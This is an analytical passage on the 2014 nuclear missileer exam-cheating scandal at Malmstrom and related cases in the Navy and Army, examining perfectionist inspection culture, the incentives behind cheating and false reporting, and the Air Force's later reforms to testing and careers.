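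Commanders once had a safer way to ask for help, the staff assistance visit, which was supposed to bring in experts to work on whatever worried them. By 2010, according to the Defense Science Board, headquarters chose the subjects, scheduled a visit six months before each surety inspection, received the results and required the commander to respond to each criticism. A commander who admitted a weakness to the visitors was in effect reporting it to higher headquarters. Several commanders thought the visits existed to protect headquarters staff from the embarrassment of a failed inspection. In 2013 the Board found that ordinary assistance visits had improved, but that nuclear surety visits still resembled inspections.

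Official statistics could hide problems even when they were accurate. The Independent Review team often saw charts that put a unit's staffing at 100 percent. In one fairly typical case, the unit had nearly its full number of people, but only 40 percent of its authorized journeymen and supervisors and 140 percent of its authorized apprentices. The experienced people were too busy to train the apprentices. Commanders could have alerted headquarters by lowering their units' readiness ratings, but they were usually reluctant to.

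Minot's inspection in March 2013 had a similar problem. The wing received "excellent" in 14 areas, "satisfactory" in seven and "marginal" in one, missile crew operations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cold Comfort* (2013). Government Executive's *Air Force Missileer Weaknesses Worse Than Previously Thought* (2014) reported that the marginal rating combined the crews' scores with higher ones for support staff such as cooks and facility managers, and that the crews would otherwise have failed. The wing then publicly called the whole inspection a success.

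Dedicated crews also hid weaknesses without meaning to. Missile maintainers took spare test equipment to remote sites because they expected some of it to fail, and they worked 14 to 16 hours a day. Leaders saw the missiles stayed on alert and concluded that the situation was acceptable.

### The argument that "micro-perfection generates macro-risk"

The Independent Review concluded that demanding perfection in small matters had made the whole mission riskier, or in its words, "micro-perfection generates macro-risk". It argued that leaders treated trivial errors as seriously as dangerous ones and added procedures to prevent both. These procedures used up time, people and attention that units needed for more important work.

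Suppose that a unit suspends five people after routine dental visits and that 80 colleagues work longer hours to replace them. There are 16 colleagues for each suspended person, so the suspensions reduce the total risk of a serious error only if a dental visit adds more than 16 times as much risk per person as fatigue does. That seems unlikely for a filling. Nuclear work also requires two certified people to be present, so an alert partner can catch one person's mistake, but this protection is weaker if both are tired.

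Warhead maintenance is a better documented example. Between May and August 2010, technicians at one missile wing found 55 warhead components with small defects, mostly cosmetic, that their manuals did not cover. Each time, they had to write a report, return the component to storage and wait for an engineer's decision, and the crew lost about a day. The Defense Science Board reported that engineers judged 52 of the 55 components serviceable. Requests to engineers about these components had risen from 100 in 2007 to 1,100 in 2010, according to Kristensen. Aging equipment and poor manuals explain part of the rise, but the Board also blamed a fear of risk, since maintenance supervisors had once made such judgments themselves.

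In 2013 the Board added that this system caused unnecessary handling of nuclear components. A precaution against scratches therefore created more opportunities to damage a warhead. The precaution still had some value, because the engineers did not clear the other three components. Clearer manuals could have kept the protection and avoided most of the delays.

The Independent Review went further and claimed that the culture of inspection and risk avoidance created more risk than it avoided. The reviewers did not estimate how much risk it created or avoided. The examples support the narrower conclusion that some precautions probably did more harm than good.

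The case for strictness in nuclear work is strong. In 2008, the *Phase I Report* of the Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management blamed the Air Force's mishandling of weapons on an erosion of focus, expertise and discipline. Although the Defense Science Board was critical of inspections, it argued in 2011 that nuclear work puts a premium on doing things "exactly right and as prescribed every time". The Board cited the shortcuts that had contributed to the Minot flight and wanted more detailed instructions for handling weapons. Global Strike Command was revising about 190 documents to provide them.

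A more recent accident supports the same view. In May 2014, a maintenance team at F.E. Warren was troubleshooting a Minuteman III missile when the team leader took a step that was not in the technical instructions. The mistake caused about $1.8 million of damage, according to Air Force Global Strike Command, but injured nobody. The leader had been properly trained for the task, so training alone was not enough to prevent the mistake.

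Colonel Stanley defended the harshness of pass-or-fail inspections after Malmstrom failed one in August 2013. In his statement for the 341st Missile Wing, he argued that conventional units face real enemies, while nuclear units must create similar pressure through very tough inspections. That is a good reason for difficult exercises, such as the one Malmstrom failed, which revealed a serious weakness in retaking a silo, but a weak reason for strictness about paper files, because an enemy would not test them.

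Inspections and crackdowns were sometimes justified. In 2013, Lt. Col. Jay Folds, the deputy commander who announced the removal of the 17 officers at Minot, accused crews of tolerating violations of weapons safety rules "in the name of not inconveniencing yourselves". Investigators found that another officer had deliberately broken a safety rule in a way that could have compromised launch codes, according to Burns, and less strictness would not have solved that problem.

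The leaders of the Independent Review did not reject perfection altogether. In USNI Blog's *The Independent Review of the Nuclear Enterprise*, Admiral Harvey repeated the criticism of micro-perfection but also wrote that the forces would fail at the mission completely unless they carried it out "totally right, every day". General Welch told the Senate in February 2008 that the scope of inspections was "too thin", as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, and six years later he found that inspections had taken over the mission. Welch's two positions are compatible because his 2008 complaint was that inspections tested too little of what units had to do, and a large number of file checks would not have fixed that.

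One compromise is to be strict where an error could be dangerous and relaxed elsewhere, but someone has to understand what each detail is for, because it can be hard to tell in advance which errors are dangerous. An inspector who objected to Minot's use of a sheet of paper to mark harmless missiles might have seemed as pedantic as the one who measured stickers. But the marking helps a crew tell a nuclear warhead from a harmless one, while a sticker half an inch too small conveys the same information as a larger one.

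### From compliance theater to false records

Most of the PRP's extra work was done to show compliance and had little other use, but it wasn't faked. Staff did review the old files, and the airmen did visit the medical office. An Air Force supply unit in Utah was an even clearer example. It had to keep two years of paper printouts of data that it already held electronically. The unit produced about 400,000 pages every quarter, so it had to store about 3.2 million pages at a time. Inspectors checked that none were missing, although the Defense Science Board called the paper virtually worthless.

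A record is false when it describes a check that nobody made or a condition that does not exist. An airman who invents stress to escape duty creates a false record, even if the medical office processes it correctly. Minot's combined crew rating is harder to classify. If the scoring rules required inspectors to include the support staff, nobody falsified the result, but anyone who read it as a measure of launch crews would have been mistaken.

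Impossible demands can push people from staging compliance for inspectors toward falsifying records. The Independent Review concluded that wing and submarine commanders could not fully comply with all their instructions. Some commanders and airmen had told the Defense Science Board that following even a majority of the Air Force's instructions would leave them unable to perform their basic mission. Such a commander has to leave something undone. If superiors will accept only full compliance, the commander must either admit the omission and risk punishment or let the records suggest that the unit did everything.

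The best documented case of falsified safety records comes from the submarine USS Hampton. The Associated Press' *Nuclear sub crew faked its inspection records* (October 2007) reported that sailors had skipped a required daily analysis of the reactor's chemistry and radioactivity for more than a month, then falsified records to hide it. A later Navy report found that crew members had falsified weekly chemical tests of the reactor's cooling water as far back as November 2006. The Navy disciplined 11 officers and sailors for falsifying tests and cheating on advancement exams, according to Fox News' *11 aboard Navy sub disciplined for fraud, cheating*. It also dismissed the commanding officer and the chief engineer.

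The Hampton was a nuclear-powered attack submarine, not part of the nuclear missile force. The check its crew falsified was also useful, since the wrong chemical levels can damage a reactor. The Navy found no damage to the core and said that nobody had been in danger, but the crew could not have known that from made-up records. The published accounts do not explain why the crew skipped the tests. They may have been avoiding tedious work or hiding an earlier lapse, so the case is not clear evidence that excessive inspection leads to falsification.

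It does show that false records and exam cheating could occur in the same crew. Cheating also lasted for years in the Navy's reactor training. Investigators believed that a file of past exams and answer keys for engineering supervisors had gone missing between 2004 and 2006. Bradley (2014), in *34 Sailors Expelled After Naval Reactors Cheating Investigation*, reported that the file then circulated among sailors at a training ship for at least seven years. The Navy expelled 34 of them.

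The Hampton case also supports keeping some routine checks. During a routine examination, other members of the submarine's squadron found that the crew had skipped tests, according to HeraldNet's *Sailors skipped nuclear sub safety checks*. Without that examination, the Navy would have had only the crew's records, which listed tests that nobody had performed.

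## How far the demand for perfection explains the cheating

Nobody has shown that a demand for perfect scores led the Hampton's crew to falsify its records. At Malmstrom, the Air Force's investigators did blame such a demand. Their explanation has four premises:

1. Commanders used exam scores to decide officers' careers.
2. Officers believed that only a score of 100 was safe.
3. This belief moved them to share answers.
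4. Without it, they would not have done so.

The first three could be true and the fourth false, if officers would have cheated anyway for some other reason.

### Testing the premises

The first premise relies on what Secretary James heard at all three missile bases and on the accounts of former officers. It is better supported for instructor jobs than for long careers. The Department of Defense's Independent Review found that most officers on a first missile tour did not expect to stay in the field afterward. For them, the main reward for a high score was probably an instructor's job and six fewer alerts a month.

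The second premise has the best support, since generals, investigators and former officers all described the belief. But the belief existed at all three wings, and for about 60 percent of Malmstrom's missileers, investigators found no evidence that they had exchanged answers. The belief was therefore not enough to make every officer cheat.

The third premise concerns motives, and most of the evidence comes from people who cheated. Brian Weeden, who served at Malmstrom from 2001 to 2004, told NPR that everyone he knew who cheated "did so to survive". In another interview, NPR's *Air Force Proficiency Cheating* (2014), Weeden described checking new deputies' exams for their first couple of months and sending them back to questions they had gotten wrong. He thought a bad early result could hurt a deputy for three or four years, and that this harm far outweighed the ethical violation. This supports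 the third premise, although he was protecting the deputies' careers, not his own.

Other accounts fit this explanation less well. A launch officer who left the Air Force in 2011 told Time that cheating had sometimes saved him from failing. He also said that some colonels were so lazy that they phoned him to fill in the answers on their quarterly tests. Those colonels already had successful careers. This is one anonymous officer's account, but it suggests that people also cheat to pass or to avoid work.

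The fourth premise is about what would have happened otherwise. Let c₁ be the share of officers who exchanged answers under the demand for perfection, and c₀ the share who would have done so without it. The demand then accounts for this fraction of the cheating:

(c₁ − c₀) / c₁

At Malmstrom, the share of officers who cheated under the demand for perfection (c₁) was at least 37 percent. The fourth premise, taken literally, requires that none would have cheated without it (c₀ = 0). If c₁ was 37 percent, the demand accounts for 73 percent of the cheating if 10 percent of officers would have cheated anyway, 46 percent if 20 percent would have, and 19 percent if 30 percent would have. Nobody could observe c₀ directly, so the best available evidence comes from other periods, bases and parts of the military.

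### Cheating since the 1970s

Bruce Blair, who later campaigned to eliminate nuclear weapons, was a launch officer at Malmstrom in the early 1970s. "I don't think that I know anybody who didn't cheat," he told the news service McClatchy, in a report quoted by Gawker. An anonymous officer who served there from 2006 to 2010 estimated in the same report that perhaps 5 percent of officers did not cheat.

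Weeden's account is milder. He told NPR that hints and tips were common in his time, but that he knew of no case in which people shared all the answers to a test. According to a Los Angeles Times article quoted in The Week's *The Air Force still doesn't get it*, he also said that most officers did not seek actual answers and that some refused to exchange any information about tests.

Some of these accounts come from the same people. The Los Angeles Times and McClatchy both appear to have relied on Blair, Weeden and the same anonymous officer, and Weeden was also one of the eight former officers NPR reached. In all, perhaps a dozen former missileers described the cheating to these outlets. Their accounts can establish that the cheating went back many years, but not how common it was in any given year.

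Officers who cheated in the 1970s seem to have been under pressure to be perfect, so the age of the cheating probably doesn't count against the fourth premise. By Lt. Col. Little's account, the slogan "perfection is the standard" is about as old as the cheating Blair described. A reader who was a launch officer from 1973 to 1977 commented under Lowther's article that crews of that time spoke of "Management By Fear".

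Changes over time are more informative. Weeden talked to missileers who had served as far back as the 1970s and concluded that the pressure to be perfect had grown as leaders used scores for more than measuring proficiency. Cheating also seems to have become more serious, moving from hints toward complete sets of answers. The investigators' explanation predicts that cheating would worsen as pressure grew, but inspections became stricter and phones became common in the same period, and these changes may also have contributed.

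Missileers could also cheat without phones. The officer who left in 2011 told Time that they wrote out answer keys on paper, some of which listed only how many times each letter was the correct answer.

Many officers may have cheated largely because their colleagues already did. Tony Carr, a retired Air Force officer, pointed out to the Associated Press that three-quarters of the accused at Malmstrom were lieutenants, who were "probably not pioneers". A lieutenant who arrives at a base where everyone trades hints may join in without thinking much about promotion.

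Habit alone is a less convincing explanation. Missileers usually served tours of about four years, so the force had replaced its junior officers roughly ten times since Blair's day. A custom that each new group has to learn will probably fade unless it remains useful, and the need for high scores would have kept cheating useful.

### Whether the other two wings were clean

The wings at Malmstrom, Minot and F.E. Warren all demanded perfection. If officers at all three exchanged answers on a large scale, the system they shared becomes a much more likely cause of the cheating at Malmstrom. If only Malmstrom's officers did so, something local must have mattered a great deal.

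At the Department of Defense briefing in March 2014, General Wilson said Holmes's team had found no evidence of cheating outside Malmstrom. Wilson had also asked every missile crew member to disclose any knowledge of compromised tests, under the rules of the Personnel Reliability Program, and nobody at the other two wings reported any.

A skeptical reporter asked whether investigators had done any forensic analysis at the other wings. Wilson answered that "everybody has rights" and that agents would have followed any phone evidence that led to another base. Helene Cooper of The New York Times said the Air Force seemed to have examined Malmstrom more deeply than the other bases. In NPR's *Air Force Roots Out Cheaters In Ranks*, Pentagon correspondent Tom Bowman said reporters never got adequate answers about whether investigators had looked at phones at other bases.

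Wilson's point about rights was reasonable, since agents can't search hundreds of phones just because their owners do the same job as the suspects. But the Center for Public Integrity reported that a missile crew member at F.E. Warren had received some of the drug-related messages that started the inquiry. Wilson did not make clear whether agents had searched that officer's phone for exam material.

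The lack of confessions is weak evidence if officers were unlikely to confess. Suppose that 100 officers at a wing had cheated or knew about cheating. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of admitting it, the chance that all would stay silent is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 percent. If each had a 1 percent chance, the chance of silence rises to 37 percent. The 1 percent figure may be closer to the truth, because an officer who confessed risked losing certification for nuclear duty and exposing friends, and nobody at Malmstrom had reported the exchange in two years.

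Edward Warren, who served at F.E. Warren Air Force Base until 2013, told NPR that officers could either accept a poor career or help one another out, "and that is what most people did". The Air Force documents mentioned earlier contained hints of possible cheating at Minot too.

The January 2014 retest doesn't settle the matter. Of the 472 officers tested, 21 failed. At the historical failure rate of about 3 percent, about 14 would have failed, and 21 or more would fail by chance about 5 percent of the time. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Pentagon's press secretary nevertheless called the pass rate "in line with historical averages". The extra failures could mean that some officers had relied on help, or only that the exam was unannounced. Since most of those tested served at the other two wings, results for each wing would have been more useful than the total.

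Wilson could accurately say that investigators had found no evidence of cheating at the other wings. But their checks were too weak to rule it out, and Warren's testimony makes it likely that people cheated at F.E. Warren.

### Ringleaders, low morale, pointless tests and dishonesty

Wilson said that if the four officers at the center had served elsewhere, "we might have been talking about this at another base". The four and their phones help explain how answers spread so widely and why investigators could trace them. But at least 28 other officers also sent answers, and the four could not have built such a network if nobody had wanted the answers.

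It is also unlikely that four unusually dishonest officers ended up at the same base by chance. With three wings of equal size and random assignment, the probability is 1 in 27. More likely, they influenced one another or found a base where sharing answers was already acceptable. Wilson's account is compatible with the investigators' explanation if pressure made officers want answers and these four supplied many of them.

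Low morale is a broader explanation, and several figures gathered by the Center for Public Integrity support it. In a 2008 survey of more than 8,000 nuclear weapons personnel, 37 percent of those in the Air Force wanted to do nuclear work until they retired, compared with 62 percent in the Navy and 83 percent in the Army. A study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found that missileers' court-martial rate was more than twice the Air Force average in 2011 and 2012. The Associated Press reported that none of the 15 trainees in one of the investigators' focus groups wanted to be a missileer.

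This discontent has well-known sources. According to a 2012 Air Force report quoted by Time, commanders routinely told nuclear airmen that they were in a "sunset business". Weeden, who was on alert during the attacks of 11 September 2001, afterward doubted his leaders' claim that the missiles were protecting the country. Lowther argued that missileers were more likely to make mistakes and deliberately break rules once they felt undervalued and stuck in a dead-end field.

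Low morale explains carelessness, such as leaving blast doors open, better than it explains the pursuit of perfect scores. An officer who had given up on the job could have scored 92 and remained qualified. But an officer who hated alert duty had a strong reason to want 100, because a high score was a way out of it. Low morale therefore probably increased the effect of the score system. This also suggests that if commanders had chosen instructors by some other measure, unhappy officers would have tried to manipulate that one.

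Officers may also have felt less guilty about cheating on tests they considered pointless. The officer who left in 2011 told Time that the exams no longer tested "your ability to be a missile operator", only the ability to take tests. The Department of Defense's Independent Review similarly concluded that people placed less value on integrity in taking the tests because the tests mattered more to their careers than their validity justified. Still, officers would have had little reason to cheat on a pointless test if it had no consequences, and anyone who cheated had a motive to disparage the test afterward.

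Other leaders blamed the officers' character. Colonel Stanley's resignation note condemned the "extraordinary selfish actions" of those involved. Differences in character probably explain why some officers refused to share answers while others with the same incentives accepted them, but they explain much less well why at least 71 officers at one base took part. The Air Force did not deliberately send its least honest lieutenants to Malmstrom, so if dishonesty alone caused the cheating, the other two wings should have had about as much cheating. That is hard to reconcile with Wilson's claim that it did not extend beyond Malmstrom.

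### Bomber crews and Navy reactor instructors

Bomber crews and the Navy's reactor instructors in Charleston also worked under high nuclear standards but had different exams. The instructors taught sailors to run the reactors on submarines and aircraft carriers and did not handle nuclear weapons.

| | Malmstrom missileers | Navy reactor instructors | Bomber crews |
|---|---|---|---|
| What helped a career | High scores on monthly exams | Passing a qualification exam required for promotion to chief petty officer | Flying hours, sorties and a commander's recommendation |
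| Form of testing | Three exams a month | One of five versions of an exam, in a predictable order | Monthly test of emergency steps, quarterly test from a published list of questions, full evaluation every 17 months |
| How people got answers improperly | Phones, paper and hints | Stolen answer file | No scandal reported in the 2014 reviews |
| Confirmed or still suspected of involvement | 79 upheld cases, plus those that criminal investigators kept | 46 sailors | None reported |

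The Navy case is the stronger evidence against the fourth premise. *Navy kicks out 34 for nuke cheating ring* (Burns, 2014) reported that the missing file of past exams held all 600 answers to the five versions. Sailors shared it by personal email, disks and thumb drives, along with a "Pencil Number" that identified the version a colleague would get. The questions had hardly changed since 2004. Of the 78 sailors implicated, the Navy cleared 32 and expelled 34. Two received suspended punishments, and ten remained under criminal investigation.

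The instructors needed to qualify, and their careers did not depend on a run of perfect scores. Cheating can therefore spread through a nuclear unit even when no one demands perfect scores. But in both groups, one exam could shape a career, answers were easy to get, and people thought they would not be caught. Admiral John Richardson, who met each of the accused sailors, repeatedly heard that the risk had seemed low and the work stressful. According to the Department of Defense's Independent Review, some had moved their families and bought homes in Charleston, and they routinely studied after 12-hour days.

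The Navy case also shows that fear of discovery can affect whether people report cheating. The sailor who reported it did so after seeing news of the Malmstrom scandal, which made him more worried about being caught. His career still depended on the exam, but he now saw a greater risk in staying silent. Bradley reported that investigators proved 32 people aboard the training ship had known about the scheme, and that seven of them said they had stayed silent because they feared repercussions.

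The Navy's inquiry reveals less about deeper causes than Holmes's. It covered over 800 people in more than 950 interviews, but the Independent Review found that the inquiry had focused on the accused and had not examined whether the wider organization was partly responsible.

The example of bomber crews suggests that high standards alone do not produce exam cheating. At the Department of Defense briefing, Wilson described their tests as a healthier model. Each crew member's full evaluation includes an open-book exam, a closed-book exam, a simulator session for emergencies and an observed mission. Crews receive a "master question file" in advance, so they can study the questions openly. NPR reported that they are scored as part of a team, which gives them a legitimate reason to help one another.

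But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the testing system. Bomber crews usually want to fly, while many missileers wanted fewer alerts. No investigator is known to have searched bomber crews' phones for exam answers, so cheating among them may have gone undetected. And if everyone has the questions beforehand, sharing them isn't cheating, so some of the difference may come from how cheating is defined.

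### False reports in the US Army

*Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) found a similar problem in a much larger organization, the Army. The two military researchers held discussions with scores of officers and some civilians. Participants included captains at two bases, some of them Marines, majors at Fort Leavenworth, Pentagon staff officers, and former battalion and brigade commanders.

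The study began with the amount of mandatory training. A 2002 Army War College study had calculated that company commanders had to fit 297 days of required training into 256 available days. Even a commander who used every available day would have left 41 days of training, or about 14 percent, undone. In 2012, Army inspectors visited 16 locations and found none where companies could complete all the required training and administrative tasks in their preparation cycle.

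Officers seldom felt able to report that they had not complied, so they decided which tasks to do properly and which only to report as done. Wong and Gerras argued that after many false reports, officers became "ethically numb". They used the term "ethical fading" to explain how people can compromise their integrity and still believe it is intact.

The Army's situation was more extreme than Malmstrom's in one way. A missileer could pass honestly and accept the consequences of a less-than-perfect record, but a company commander could not fit 297 days of training into 256. Unless superiors were willing to hear that the work was unfinished, the demand led almost directly to false reports.

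The Strategy Bridge's *Which Way Lies Salvation?* (2015) called the study "incisive, well-researched". RallyPoint's *Army's paradox* noted that some readers thought it unfairly attacked the integrity of the officer corps. How To Lt Blog's *Review of Lying to Ourselves* criticized the method most directly, objecting that the study relied completely on what participants said about themselves.

That objection is right about frequency, because Wong and Gerras did not take a random sample and their discussions can't show what share of Army reports were false. It is a weaker reason to doubt that false reporting happened, since officers have little to gain by confessing to dishonesty. The training figures independently show that full compliance was impossible.

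The bigger difficulty, as at Malmstrom, is that the false reporting may be older than the growth in requirements. Wong and Gerras acknowledged in *Lying to Ourselves, Part Three* that the behavior might have existed in the Army "since time immemorial", in which case the added requirements could have made it worse but did not create it. Their study is good evidence that impossible demands can produce false reports among people who consider themselves honest, but it did not measure how many reports would have been false under lighter demands.

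### Whether blaming the system excuses the cheats

At the March 2014 briefing, a reporter told Wilson that blaming perfectionism sounded "almost like an excuse". Wilson replied that 99.5 percent of the 25,000 people in Global Strike Command did their jobs with excellence every day. The figure was misleading because most of those people did not take missile exams. The 100 officers under investigation were 0.4 percent of the command but about half of Malmstrom's missileers.

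Cause and responsibility are separate questions. A badly designed incentive can lead more people to cheat, even though each of them still chooses to do it. The Department of Defense's Independent Review described the career pressures in detail and still concluded that they "do not justify cheating". General Welsh also said there was "absolutely no excuse for the breach of integrity", according to Air Force Global Strike Command. His statement is consistent with the investigators' account of the causes.

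The two questions are somewhat related, because people usually blame someone less if doing the right thing would have badly hurt that person. Weeden said nobody he knew would have cheated if they had had any other choice. They did have one, which Warren described as taking "your lumps" and not having much of a career. That is a lot for a young officer to give up, and it makes the cheating easier to understand. But it is far from having no choice, especially for officers who sent answers to many others.

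Blaming commanders also does not make the officers who cheated less responsible. A commander can be fully responsible for rewarding perfect scores and ignoring signs of cheating while the lieutenant who sends the answers is fully responsible for sending them.

### Records that could settle the question

Exam records could have revealed whether officers at the other wings shared answers, without anyone searching a phone. Missileers took each exam in several sittings, so shared answers should have raised the scores of those who took it later. In the earlier model based on the retest, about 25 percent of honest officers get a perfect score, or about nine in a first sitting of 35. If 37 percent of a later sitting of the same size had the answers and the rest worked honestly, about 53 percent would get perfect scores, or around 18 people.

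Only some of the officers involved would have cheated in any one month. If a tenth of the later group had the answers, its expected number of perfect scores would rise from about 9 to 11, which could easily be chance. But officers took three exams a month, so two years would give 72 exams, and a gap of that size across all of them would be very hard to explain by chance. Analysts would have to allow for weaker officers choosing later sittings, and for commanders using several versions of an exam, as Time reported some did.

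Other records could help explain the officers' motives. If commanders had chosen instructors mainly by score, selection files would show that officers with averages of 100 got the jobs far more often than equally experienced officers with averages of 97. If the Air Force had given the suspended officers the same unannounced exam as everyone else, before any retraining, their results would have shown how many could pass without help.

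Testing the fourth premise would require an experiment. The Air Force could have stopped recording scores at only one of the three wings, while keeping the exams and security the same at all three. If the advantage of taking the exam later then shrank only at that wing, the recorded scores would be a likely cause. Instead, the Air Force changed the whole missile force at about the same time as it punished dozens of officers, so fear of punishment could also explain any later decline in cheating.

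## What changed in tests and inspections after 2014

The Air Force first changed how it recorded monthly exam results. According to Lowther, it switched from percentage scores to pass or fail almost immediately after Holmes's team finished its work in February 2014. It no longer kept the scores, so commanders could not use them to rank officers. An officer who scored 93 now had the same record as one who scored 100, and so had no reason to seek help with the last two questions. Jacobson (2014) reported that March, in *ICBM FORCE LEADERS REMOVED FROM COMMAND IN CHEATING SCANDAL*, that the pass mark stayed at 90 percent.

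### The penalty that pass-fail grading left in place

Pass-fail grading removes the reward for a perfect score but keeps the penalty for failing. In the earlier model based on the January 2014 retest, an officer who answers 95.5 percent of questions correctly passes 95.6 percent of exams. That officer's chance of failing at least one exam is about 13 percent in a month of three exams (1 − 0.956³) and about 80 percent in a year of 36. For an officer who answers 98 percent of questions correctly, the chance is less than 1 percent in a month and about 10 percent in a year.

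Let F be what a failed exam costs an officer in retraining, embarrassment and lost prospects. Without a ranking, shared answers are useful only for preventing a failure. For the 95.5 percent officer, cheating on a month's exams is then worthwhile if:

0.13F > dL + g

As in the earlier model, the right side is the expected loss from being caught plus the officer's dislike of acting dishonestly. Under the old system, the same officer would have failed to get three perfect scores in about 98 months out of 100, so they had a reason to want help nearly every month. For the 98 percent officer, the 0.13 drops below 0.01.

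Pass-fail grading therefore removes most of the temptation to cheat for strong officers, but less of it for weak ones. Any cheating that continued would also be more dangerous, because it would hide officers who don't know enough to pass. Under the old system, shared answers often turned a 95 into a 100, which hid very little.

The size of F depended on commanders. A pass-fail record still shows failures, so if commanders kept barring officers from becoming instructors after one failure, weaker officers still had a strong reason to cheat.

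### From 36 exams a year to one every 18 months

Lowther reported that by February 2015 the missile wings had replaced the monthly exams with an extra monthly session in the launch-center simulator.

This was part of a larger effort to test missileers the way the Air Force tests aircrews. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rebuilding the Missile Force* (2016), Lt. Col. Russell Williford, who led the Force Improvement Program's assessment of missile operations, found that missile crews faced several evaluations a year, while pilots had one every 12 to 15 months. General Wilson told the magazine he wanted to copy the aircrews' 17-month evaluation cycle, master question file and short list of emergency steps, called "Bold Face".

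The longer cycle came first: in late May 2014, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFGSC Rolls Out Missileer Cure* quoted Wilson as saying that evaluations had already moved to a 15-to-18-month cycle. The detailed rules are in Air Force Global Strike Command's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT) Crew Standardization and Evaluation* (2024), which the command issued in June 2023 and amended a year later. The amendment was due to expire within a year, so some details may have changed.

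| | Before the scandal | Spring 2014 | Rules of 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written exams | Three a month | Three a month | One open-book exam at least every 18 months |
| Questions | 20 to 30 | 20 to 30 | Usually 20, from a bank of 100 |
| Pass mark | 90 percent | 90 percent | 85 percent |
| What the Air Force records | Percentage score | Pass or fail | Pass or fail |
| Must-know list | None | Planned | Boldface, with a pass mark of 100 percent |
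| After a failure | No alerts until the officer retrains and passes | The same | No alerts until the officer studies and passes |

The lower frequency did far more than pass-fail grading to reduce the risk of failure. Under the old schedule, the 95.5 percent officer would have taken 54 exams in 18 months, with about a 91 percent chance of failing at least one. Pass-fail grading alone would not have changed that. Under the newer rules, the officer takes one 20-question exam in that time, may get three questions wrong, and has about a 1 percent chance of failing, assuming the questions are equally difficult. But a written exam every 18 months reveals gaps in knowledge much more slowly, so the wings now depend on simulator sessions to find them.

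The Boldface list keeps the zero-defect standard for a few urgent actions and drops it for everything else on paper. Even for those actions, the examiner requires the right actions in the right order, but not exact wording. An officer can demonstrate them in the simulator instead of taking a written exam.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changes Take Root in Missile Community* described a plan for a standardized bank of up to 500 things that crew members must know. If officers could study the questions openly, leaked ones would give no advantage, and examiners would have less room to surprise them with obscure questions. Under the 2023 rules, however, each wing writes its own "Secure Question Bank" of 100 questions. Officers can consult the source manuals during the exam, but the rules do not provide for giving them the questions beforehand.

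Officers have much less to gain from a leak than they did in 2013, but a secret bank of 100 questions is easy to expose. A wing with 190 missileers, as Malmstrom had in 2014, would give about ten of these exams a month. If each exam were drawn separately at random and everyone passed on the questions, one month's exams would reveal about 89 percent of the bank (1 − 0.8¹⁰). In practice, the wing prepares several fixed versions, so an officer might receive the same exam a friend has already taken.

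### Simulator ratings as the new measure

Once the written scores were gone, commanders needed another way to choose among officers. Lt. Col. Little told NPR that simulator performance and reputation among peers would count for more in promotions. Simulator work is closer to the real job than a written exam, but commanders could end up ranking officers by simulator results as they had by exam scores.

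Evaluators rate each simulator evaluation Q1, Q2 or Q3, where Q3 means unqualified, and the rating goes on the officer's record. One requirement for the command's crew excellence award is at least four Q1 ratings. If commanders came to treat a Q2 the way they once treated a test score of 90, officers would again be under pressure to do better than pass.

Two features make this less likely. Three grades give commanders much less to rank by than a percentage score. An evaluator can also award a Q1 despite noting errors, and can overlook a momentary mistake that a crew corrects before it does any harm.

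The rules are much stricter in "critical" areas such as nuclear surety, safety procedures and the steps for carrying out a launch order, where one unsatisfactory grade makes the whole evaluation a Q3. The critical areas also include crew discipline and "professional qualities", which leave more to the evaluator's judgment than a missed launch step does.

Officers could still tell each other what was in a simulator evaluation. Wings must keep at least two evaluation scripts in use and retire each one within six months. In six months, a wing of 190 officers would evaluate about 63 of them, or roughly 32 crews, so each of two scripts would serve about 16 crews. A crew that learned the scenario in advance could rehearse it, but this is less harmful than a leaked answer key because the crew still has to carry out the procedures correctly.

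A bigger risk is that evaluators will be lenient toward colleagues. The rules discourage squadron evaluators from testing anyone for whom they were the main trainer. Evaluators must also pass an evaluation of their own, which they can fail by missing serious errors or grading too harshly. But headquarters has to check only one evaluator per wing each year. At the recommended ratio of one evaluator to seven crew members, a wing with 190 crew members would have about 27 evaluators, so most could go many years without an outside check.

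The command also wrote down what counts as cheating, which had been unclear before the scandal. The newer rules forbid giving or receiving improper help on any exam or evaluation, and make a violation an offense under military law. They clearly cover the old custom of pointing out a wrong answer to a junior officer. Their list of examples, which is not exhaustive, does not include keeping silent about someone else's cheating.

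### Room to make mistakes in training

The extra simulator session partly restored the distinction between training and testing. Lowther wrote that crews could use it to work on weak areas without fear that a mistake would disqualify them from duty. Williford described another new exercise, a 12-hour simulated mission in which six crews practice handing over to one another. Squadrons could also adapt training to a crew's experience, which a standard written exam did not allow.

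The command applied the same idea to formal evaluations. After a simulator evaluation, the crew must review its own performance in front of the evaluators. If the officers admit an error that the evaluators missed, the evaluators are not allowed to lower their rating for it. Wings also track which questions officers miss most often, so they can correct common misunderstandings without ranking anyone.

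Training and evaluation are not completely separate. Evaluators must also be qualified instructors, and some training events are still graded. Air Force Global Strike Command does keep its training rules in a separate volume, *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT) Crew Training and Certification* (2025), which it was still revising in December 2025.

### Making crew duty worth doing

The Air Force also changed missileers' career path, because new exams would have achieved less if officers had still been competing to escape alert duty. Under the "3+3" model it introduced, missileers spend three years on crew duty and the next three mainly as instructors or evaluators or in other leadership roles, so junior officers have less reason to compete for an early exit. Air Force Global Strike Command acknowledged that the earlier focus on becoming an instructor or evaluator had put less experienced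 people in critical positions.

By late 2016, crew members had also begun to receive extra pay for alert duty, from $75 to $300 a month depending on how many alerts they stood beyond the standard seven, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Squadron and wing commanders had started standing alerts again too. This let them judge crews without relying on scores, and made alert duty look less like something successful officers leave behind.

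In the earlier model, these changes reduce V, the value of the job an officer could win by cheating. That should weaken the incentive to manipulate any measure, including the new simulator ratings, whereas a change in grading affects only the measure commanders are using at the time.

### Fewer guards in the PRP, but an uncertain change in inspections

Reform of inspections is harder to confirm. In his November 2014 speech, *Statement on the Nuclear Enterprise Review & Reforms*, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel named "over-inspection" as a systemic problem in the nuclear forces. He promised that the Pentagon would "soon finish" updating and standardizing inspections to remove redundancies and administrative burdens, but he did not name any inspection that it had abolished.

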